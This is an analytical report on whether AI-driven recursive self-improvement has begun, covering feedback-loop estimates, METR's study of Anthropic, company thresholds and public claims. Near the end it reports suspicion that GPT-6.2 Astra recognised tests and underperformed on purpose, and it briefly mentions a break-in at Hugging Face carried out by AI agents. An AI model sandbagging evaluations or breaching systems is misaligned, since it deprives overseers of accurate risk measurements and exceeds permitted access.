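1. **The return to research.** This is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1.
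2. **The effect of ability on research.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when a model's ECI score rises by one point.
3. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Across past models, each doubling of training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, so a 1 per cent gain adds about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

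The second factor is almost unknown, so they ask how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose researchers make AI 1 per cent more efficient, which raises its score by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, the new system adds about 1 per cent, which is eventually just enough to make AI another 1 per cent more efficient and keep the loop going. Above 15 per cent a point, progress accelerates without more people or computers.

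The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as staff reported with Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9 per cent with each point.

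Dividing 9 by 15 gives a *k* of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish this ratio, but it is consistent with their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. With *k* at 0.6, AI would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast as people could alone.

All three factors are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, though the first covers only pretraining. Their figure of a fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high. The table shows *k* recalculated for other values, assuming research effort triples each year.

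| Yearly growth in efficiency | *k* if productivity rose 1.4-fold over the 16 points | *k* if it rose 2-fold | *k* if it rose 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom-right corner is above 1. It combines the fastest published estimate of efficiency growth with the survey result that Cunningham and colleagues themselves distrust, so it is weak evidence for a self-sustaining loop. But the available inputs do not rule one out.

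Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running AI had a weight of 5 per cent in research effort, that growth would lower the return to research from 1 to about 0.7, unless efficiency had also started to grow faster. No company has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

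The third factor could be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers, because other algorithms may, like the transformer, help large training runs most. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms improved pretraining efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

The second factor, by contrast, probably understates the recent return. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. If productivity rose by only a fifth over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent return would be roughly at the threshold.

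The later polls have the same problem. If the newest internal model really doubled productivity compared with Mythos 5, it would exceed the threshold unless it also scored about five points higher. METR's low opinion of the polls is a good reason not to conclude that this happened. The calculation also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort. Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as staff, so the true effect per point should be smaller.

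### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2 and argues that the feedback loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates this with a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group that all of Cunningham's team belong to, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about the numbers that go into the model.

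Two changes to those numbers would each produce a gap of that size. The first is a lower estimate of how much AI has helped. With the other inputs unchanged, a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold productivity gain over the 16 ECI points, instead of a fourfold one. The smaller gain is close to the lower end of what technical workers told METR.

The other method is to infer AI's contribution from what companies spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe this method but lack the data to apply it. If a company divides its budget sensibly and spends a tenth of it on one input, 1 per cent more of that input should add about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Older studies of AI performance suggest that one ECI point has about the same effect as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If running AI takes a tenth of research spending, each point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research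 effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold.

By this method, even at the more favourable end of the range, the loop would sustain itself only if companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI. But the method works badly when a technology is new. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that spending still lagged behind what the models could do, in which case the budget share would understate the models' value.

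According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He expects each gain in ability to speed up research by less than the one before, and says that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improving AI and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, though a fast-growing artificial workforce could offset this. Rising costs would also be expected whether *k* is 0.6 or 1.1.

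### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, soon challenged Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating. It is the most detailed outside study of the loop so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw the company's data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free use of its models.

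METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

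Training compute has been growing for years, but steady growth adds about the same number of points each year, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training and was confident that a change in compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

Algorithms and data must therefore have improved even faster than the scores suggest. The table roughly estimates how much faster. It assumes that Anthropic's index behaves like the ECI, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the industry's long-run average, and that efficiency used to triple each year.

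| Source of progress | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year since |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 10 | 10 |
| Better algorithms and data | 7 | 22 |
| Total | 17 | 32 |

On these assumptions, the total rises 1.9-fold, but the contribution from algorithms and data roughly triples. METR's team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely for much the same reason. Compute was growing steadily and ideas were getting harder to find, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

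AI research assistants may be that input, but faster progress alone does not show that they are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can therefore speed up progress even if people invented it without AI's help.

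METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these explains why it lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If METR is right and AI supplies four-fifths of a doubling, AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, close to what Redwood Research expected from a true fourfold gain in staff productivity.

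Employees told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". If METR is right, machines that still fall short of good researchers have already greatly sped up a leading company's progress.

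METR did not estimate *k*, but its figures allow a rough calculation. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 15 extra points in the table, algorithms and data would have added about 10 points a year without it. That means AI has made this kind of progress about 2.2 times as fast, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.55 if the loop has settled. This is close to the figure from Cunningham and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because theirs rests on a staff survey and this one on METR's guess.

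The speed-up from the loop may not have levelled off yet, either. If the loop became strong only about a year ago, its gains have fed back only a few times. A 2.2-fold speed-up after three rounds implies a *k* of about 0.6, and after two rounds about 0.7. If the gains had fed back just once, *k* would be 1.2, and the acceleration would continue without more people or computers.

A one-time jump could also explain the doubling. When a company gives its staff a capable coding agent, research speeds up once, as it would if the company had hired many more people. The pace can then decline, as in Eth and Davidson's fizzle. The measured speed-up is therefore compatible with a self-sustaining loop but does not show that one exists.

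### Doubts about the doubling

Much of the evidence for a twofold acceleration comes from a few recent models. METR included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own earlier analysis, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include them and put the acceleration at 1.7-fold. thezvi observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single leap with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. It makes sense to include the unreleased models when measuring how fast Anthropic is moving, but no one outside the company can test them.

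The result also depends on how one analyses the scores, with METR's estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

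The index could also mislead because it mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses messier, real work at OpenAI and Google for comparison. He uses a time horizon like METR's, but with an 80 per cent success rate. On real internal tasks at OpenAI, this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had implied. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable figures.

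Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different companies and AI may be improving quickly at well-specified tasks but slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues' narrow kind of acceleration would produce this pattern. But if messy work makes up much of AI research, slow progress on it would slow the feedback loop too.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too low or too high. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a translation on the German-language site uncutnews.ch, includes both lists. The estimate could be too low because some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. It could be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

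Outsiders cannot weigh these points properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages and admits readers of the public version have to rely on its judgement far more than they should. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the full evidence, so publishing it would not have settled the matter.

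People disagree about what comes next because they disagree about how closely AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, points out that AI went from poor to excellent in field after field once developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times, and he thinks AI research is like this. Present systems work about ten times as fast as people, and an automated researcher would also work through nights and weekends, so he expects each one to do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a person. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble with engineering, which a computer can often check. They failed at tasks where an expert had to judge the quality of the result, and it is harder to arrange practice for such tasks.

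METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived, and was not confident in this finding. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and compares their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

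## Company thresholds and claims that it has begun

AI companies have to decide how careful to be before experiments like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose can be completed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set thresholds for how much help from AI in their own research would count as a warning sign. In November 2026, both announced that they had reached one. Neither said that an intelligence explosion had begun, although OpenAI's chief executive had said something close to that in July.

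### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the model abilities the company regards as dangerous. In the 2025 version, a model reached the High level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant. It reached the Critical level if it was a superhuman research agent or caused a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress.

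The fivefold speed-up does not require superior intelligence, since it could come from a very large workforce of ordinary ability or from systems that leave some tasks to people. OpenAI thus puts a fast enough pace on the same level as a machine better than human researchers. The High threshold is much lower, since an engineering assistant can be very useful while people still choose every experiment.

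On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a safety report covering both, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card at length, OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed externally, though an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. In July, OpenAI had rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

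OpenAI used five tests.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, with limited time and computing power |
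| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and make accurate predictions |

*2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Astra cut training time on the NanoGPT test by 43 per cent on average and Sol by 15 per cent. Training ran about 1.75 times as fast after Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast after Sol's. thezvi calls this a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI becomes very helpful at a task once it is good enough.

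The five tests do not closely match the 2025 definition of High, which concerned a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers. None of them measures how much faster those researchers work. A model could do well on all five and still help little if most of the delay in research comes from waiting for large training runs. thezvi thinks the tests are too few for a clear picture but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model, though outsiders don't have that experience.

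Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although Astra did much better on several other tests. So two models of similar general ability, at least by this measure, fell on opposite sides of the threshold. This fits the view that skill at AI research can rise separately from general ability. But this is only one pair of models, and an index built from many benchmarks may be too coarse to show a real difference between them.

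### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic reaches its threshold when AI's help with research causes a sustained doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how quickly the company changed its published position on whether it had done so. In an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

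Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. As worded, the threshold is also awkward to apply to one model, because the same model could double the pace at one company and increase it by a tenth at another with fewer computers.

METR's central estimates imply that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, a little short of the doubling that the threshold requires. If AI's share of the increase in pace stayed at 80 per cent, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI to be doubling the pace. One could also compare AI's contribution directly with the old pace. AI would then have to add as much progress as the company used to make in total, and an overall speed-up of 2.25 times would be enough. METR thought a true speed-up of three times possible, so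 Anthropic could have met or missed the threshold by either method.

People at METR read the evidence differently from Anthropic. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date.

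Estimates of the speed-up had been rising for months, but each analysis covered a different set of models, so the estimates do not show an acceleration from month to month. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic reported at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model in September and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR later estimated 1.9.

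The doubling may also reflect changes at Anthropic more than in AI research as a whole. The company used to trail OpenAI on the ECI, but its Claude Fable 5.2 is now level with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi sees at least some chance that Anthropic's trend changed because the company caught up in ability and resources and shifted its focus. A company that is catching up can copy methods that already work elsewhere, which is easier than finding new ones. However, METR tentatively attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which counts against this explanation.

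### What the thresholds can detect

Neither threshold shows whether a feedback loop sustains itself. The table uses the chain-reaction model, with loop strength *k*, to show how many trips round the loop it takes for AI to make research two or five times as fast. The calculation assumes that people keep contributing at a steady rate, that the stock of computers stays fixed and that AI gave no help at the start.

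| *k* | Rounds until research is at least twice as fast | Rounds until it is at least five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | never |
| 0.7 | 2 | never |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

A doubling rules out only the weakest loops. A fivefold speed-up rules out any *k* up to 0.8, but a loop with a *k* of 0.9 also reaches it eventually, and that loop's progress would die out if people stopped contributing. If each round takes six months, that loop takes three years to reach a fivefold speed-up and the loop with a *k* of 1.05 takes two. A company that knew only that it had reached a fivefold speed-up could not tell which loop it had.

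This is a reasonable choice for a safety rule. The strength of the loop is very hard to measure, and a fivefold speed-up leaves a company and its government a fifth of the usual time to prepare for each new model, whether or not the speed-up sustains itself. But thresholds chosen this way mark a degree of danger, so crossing one doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

Requiring a *sustained* speed-up also delays the point at which a company can say it has met the threshold. If a company waits six months to be sure its progress is five times as fast, it will by then have made two and a half years' worth of progress at its old pace. Anthropic avoided this delay by judging its threshold on models it had not yet built, so outsiders have to trust its forecast as well as its measurements.

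### People who say it has begun

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that humanity had reached the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* explains the term as a point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Elon Musk had announced the singularity's arrival in a social media post a few weeks earlier. In May, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made the weaker claim that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

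Google's other leaders made more specific statements in October. therandomarchivist reports that the company's co-founder Sergey Brin described Google as "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He meant that Google's researchers and models were working together on the next models. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which does not necessarily speed anything up. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. Pichai's claim is much easier to test than Altman's, because it can be checked against training times and release dates, which are matters of record.

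OpenAI's chief scientist describes the situation differently from Altman. In September, the chief scientist joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a co-founder of Anthropic and others in warning of an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group treated it as a future event that was far from certain. They listed several things that might prevent it, including limited computing power and slow training runs.

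Tim Tyler had claimed much earlier, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, that the explosion was under way. He acknowledged that machines were not yet expert programmers, but argued that they already did a great deal of programming. Compilers turn short, human-readable instructions into the many instructions a chip carries out, and other tools find errors or tidy up code. Programmers had once done all of this by hand. Tyler expected machines to take over the rest gradually. He saw no reason for a sudden speed-up when people finally dropped out, because by then machines would be writing most of the code and people would be reviewing it less and less often.

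The first part of this forecast has held up well, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code while people still direct the work. The smooth ending is more doubtful, because if research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, automating the last few per cent speeds it up more than all the earlier automation did.

Tyler's starting date is a larger problem. He traces the explosion back to the evolution of brains, which let animals try out actions in their heads before performing them, and says that mate choice, tools and the internet each made it faster. On this view the explosion was already under way in the Stone Age. The claim may be true in his sense of "explosion", but it cannot help anyone decide whether something changed in 2026.

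### Replies to the claims

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, object to the comparison between machines and people. The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. Their argument against the singularity runs roughly as follows:

1. A singularity needs machines more intelligent than people.
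2. To call machines more intelligent than people, one has to place both on a single scale.
3. No such scale exists, because machines and people are good at different things.
4. So nobody can truthfully say that machines have passed people and brought on a singularity.

Riemer and Peter also explain that the claim is tempting because AI systems talk as people do, so people imagine a mind behind the words. In their view, this made the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, look like a machine waking up. They regard the break-in as a security failure at OpenAI, whose AI agents carried it out.

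The third step is mostly right about the machines of 2026, whose results are mixed, but it would fail for a machine that beat people at everything. The first step is weaker. In the software-only model, efficiency can double faster and faster even if no copy ever becomes better than a human researcher. Measuring this means counting the months per doubling, which doesn't require ranking machines and people on a single scale.

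Tyler accepts the third step. He wrote that a "roughly human-level" machine would probably be vastly better than people in some fields and vastly worse in others. But he concluded that machines would overtake people one field at a time, with no single moment of passing, and that the explosion was therefore gradual and already in progress. He and the Sydney professors describe the machines in nearly the same way but disagree about whether an explosion requires overall superiority.

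The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a simpler complaint about Altman, Musk and the rest: "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He also argues that the claim is false on any reading. The age of abundance some technologists promised has not arrived. Employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again, which he calls the "Klarna Effect". Technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch AI off. Marcus doubts that later generations will ever call one moment the singularity, and if they do, he does not expect it to come this decade.

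His complaint about definitions is fair, but his evidence supports less than he thinks. Rehiring shows that AI is still a poor substitute for people in many ordinary jobs. It is little evidence about AI research, where progress could accelerate while most other work stayed much the same. An off switch also doesn't prevent a runaway process from starting. Fermi's team could stop their reactor by pushing a rod back in, but it had still gone critical. The process has clearly begun under the broadest definition, which requires only that AI helps to make better AI.

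### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements would end if everyone had seen every measurement inside every AI company, but others would continue unchanged.

| Disagreement | What would remain if everyone had the same data |
|---|---|
| Tyler and Marcus on whether the process has begun | Nearly all of it, because Tyler counts any feedback and Marcus expects a transformed world |
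| Tyler and the Sydney professors | Nearly all of it, because they already agree about the machines |
| Altman and Marcus | Impossible to say until Altman defines the singularity |
| Anthropic and Cotra on the threshold | Some of it, because the threshold does not settle how to count AI's contribution |
| METR and Naam on whether progress has accelerated | Perhaps half, because they also disagree about which tasks to measure |
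| Marcus and the AI Futures Project on this decade | Little, since time will show what AI can do |

In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published an update called *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, chiefly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. According to therandomarchivist, all six of the group's researchers thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of their extrapolations gave a 65 per cent chance by the end of that year. Despite the name, this system has to automate coding completely but only match the best human researcher in judgement about research. The group's timelines are among the shortest, yet it still places the explosion in the future and expects it to follow from a machine that could be no better than people at most other things.

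The factual disputes matter more for policy, but a government must choose a definition before it can settle them. A law that applied once AI "improves itself" would already cover every large developer under Tyler's definition, but none under Anthropic's, which requires a system to develop its successor fully autonomously. Lorica (2026) argues in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's findings make the question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement more prominent for regulators.

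### Whether anyone would notice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when the singularity begins. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, notices no change. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but thinks it lacks the important ability to keep learning from experience. He likens using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

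The comparison with a black hole's horizon is apt in one respect, because a feedback loop looks the same to the people inside it just before and just after *k* passes 1. But they may still be able to measure the threshold if they have the right records. A traveller who knows a black hole's mass can calculate when to expect to cross the horizon, and Fermi similarly calculated when his pile would become critical. The comparison also wrongly suggests that there is no way back. *k* could fall below 1 again as easy discoveries run out, or because a company decided to use fewer AI researchers.

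The forgetfulness of Bostrom's recruit is a less serious obstacle than it sounds. A research agent that forgets everything each evening is worse than one that learns, but a company can train the lessons from its work into the next model. The loop can still run, with the learning done between one model and the next.

The measurements needed also depend on the question. An examiner can find out whether a machine is more intelligent than people by setting it tasks and comparing its results with theirs. A few weeks of access to one model may be enough. To find out whether an intelligence explosion has begun, somebody has to follow a series of models over time, separate the effect of better research from that of more computing power, and estimate how fast people would have progressed without AI, none of which can be done by testing a single model.

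Testing a single machine is also getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and only a little higher on the harder tests for the Critical level, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and did less well on them than it could have. If this guess is right, a machine could be more intelligent than people without the tests showing it.

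The pace of progress is also hard to measure. On Anthropic's index, a company would gain about four points in three months at the old rate and about eight at the new one. If each score could be wrong by two or three points, one new model would not be enough to tell the two rates apart, and a reliable answer would take most of a year. The estimated pace also depends on what is measured. TasteVal, a benchmark that therandomarchivist describes, tests whether AI can judge which experiments are worth running. Performance on it doubles about every three months when measured by the computing power spent on experiments, but only about every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 after seeing new results on research judgement and scientific creativity.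 A sceptic could rely on the slower TasteVal figure and keep the 2028 date.

The biggest difficulty is access, because much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from models that the company has not released. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories, so people elsewhere struggle to tell how fast it is going. A runaway process of the kind in the software-only model could therefore be obvious to a few hundred employees while everyone else disputes it.

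### Interviews with 25 researchers

Some of the people best placed to notice an intelligence explosion beginning have described what they expect to see. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies and governments would and should respond, and what the risks and remedies were.

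They gave everyone the same definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI faster and better than the last time, and past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention. Under this definition AI need not be superior to people, but the process must eventually run without them, so the partly automated explosion in Tadepalli's model would not qualify.

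Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to it, in which AI first makes human researchers faster, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. One company researcher expected that a model that was really good at coding would already be almost good enough at AI research, and that superhuman research ability would follow. On this account, the process starts with skill at one kind of work, and machines surpass people later.

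The forecasts diverged on what happens after AI develops AI autonomously. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were. That could reflect what company researchers see at work or who chooses to work there.

The sample was not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject unimportant are less likely to write such papers or spend an hour discussing it. An AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories for the figures. The 20 out of 25 figure is therefore good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, but a poor estimate of opinion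 across the field. The interviews took place just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

The answers about secrecy bear most directly on whether outsiders would notice. Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

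| Reason | Points towards | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| A released model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce and worth more in research | Internal use | 10 |
| Others might misuse or copy the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and have to impress investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments might step in | Release | 7 |

Events since then support both sides. OpenAI released a model that it rated High for self-improvement, which fits the argument from revenue. But Anthropic's fastest progress appears in models that only its staff can use. Companies can also do both, as one participant suggested, by keeping their strongest model to themselves and selling cheaper ones trained from it.

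Bostrom compared the singularity to an event horizon that a traveller crosses without noticing. One company researcher used the same comparison to mean that nobody can know beforehand what it would be like to have built something that improves itself so quickly.

Participants were split over whether governments should set red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. To enforce a red line at the start of an explosion, a regulator would need an agreed definition of that start and a way to tell when a company had reached it. Companies could be transparent about their training dates, spending and internal test scores without anyone first deciding how to interpret them.
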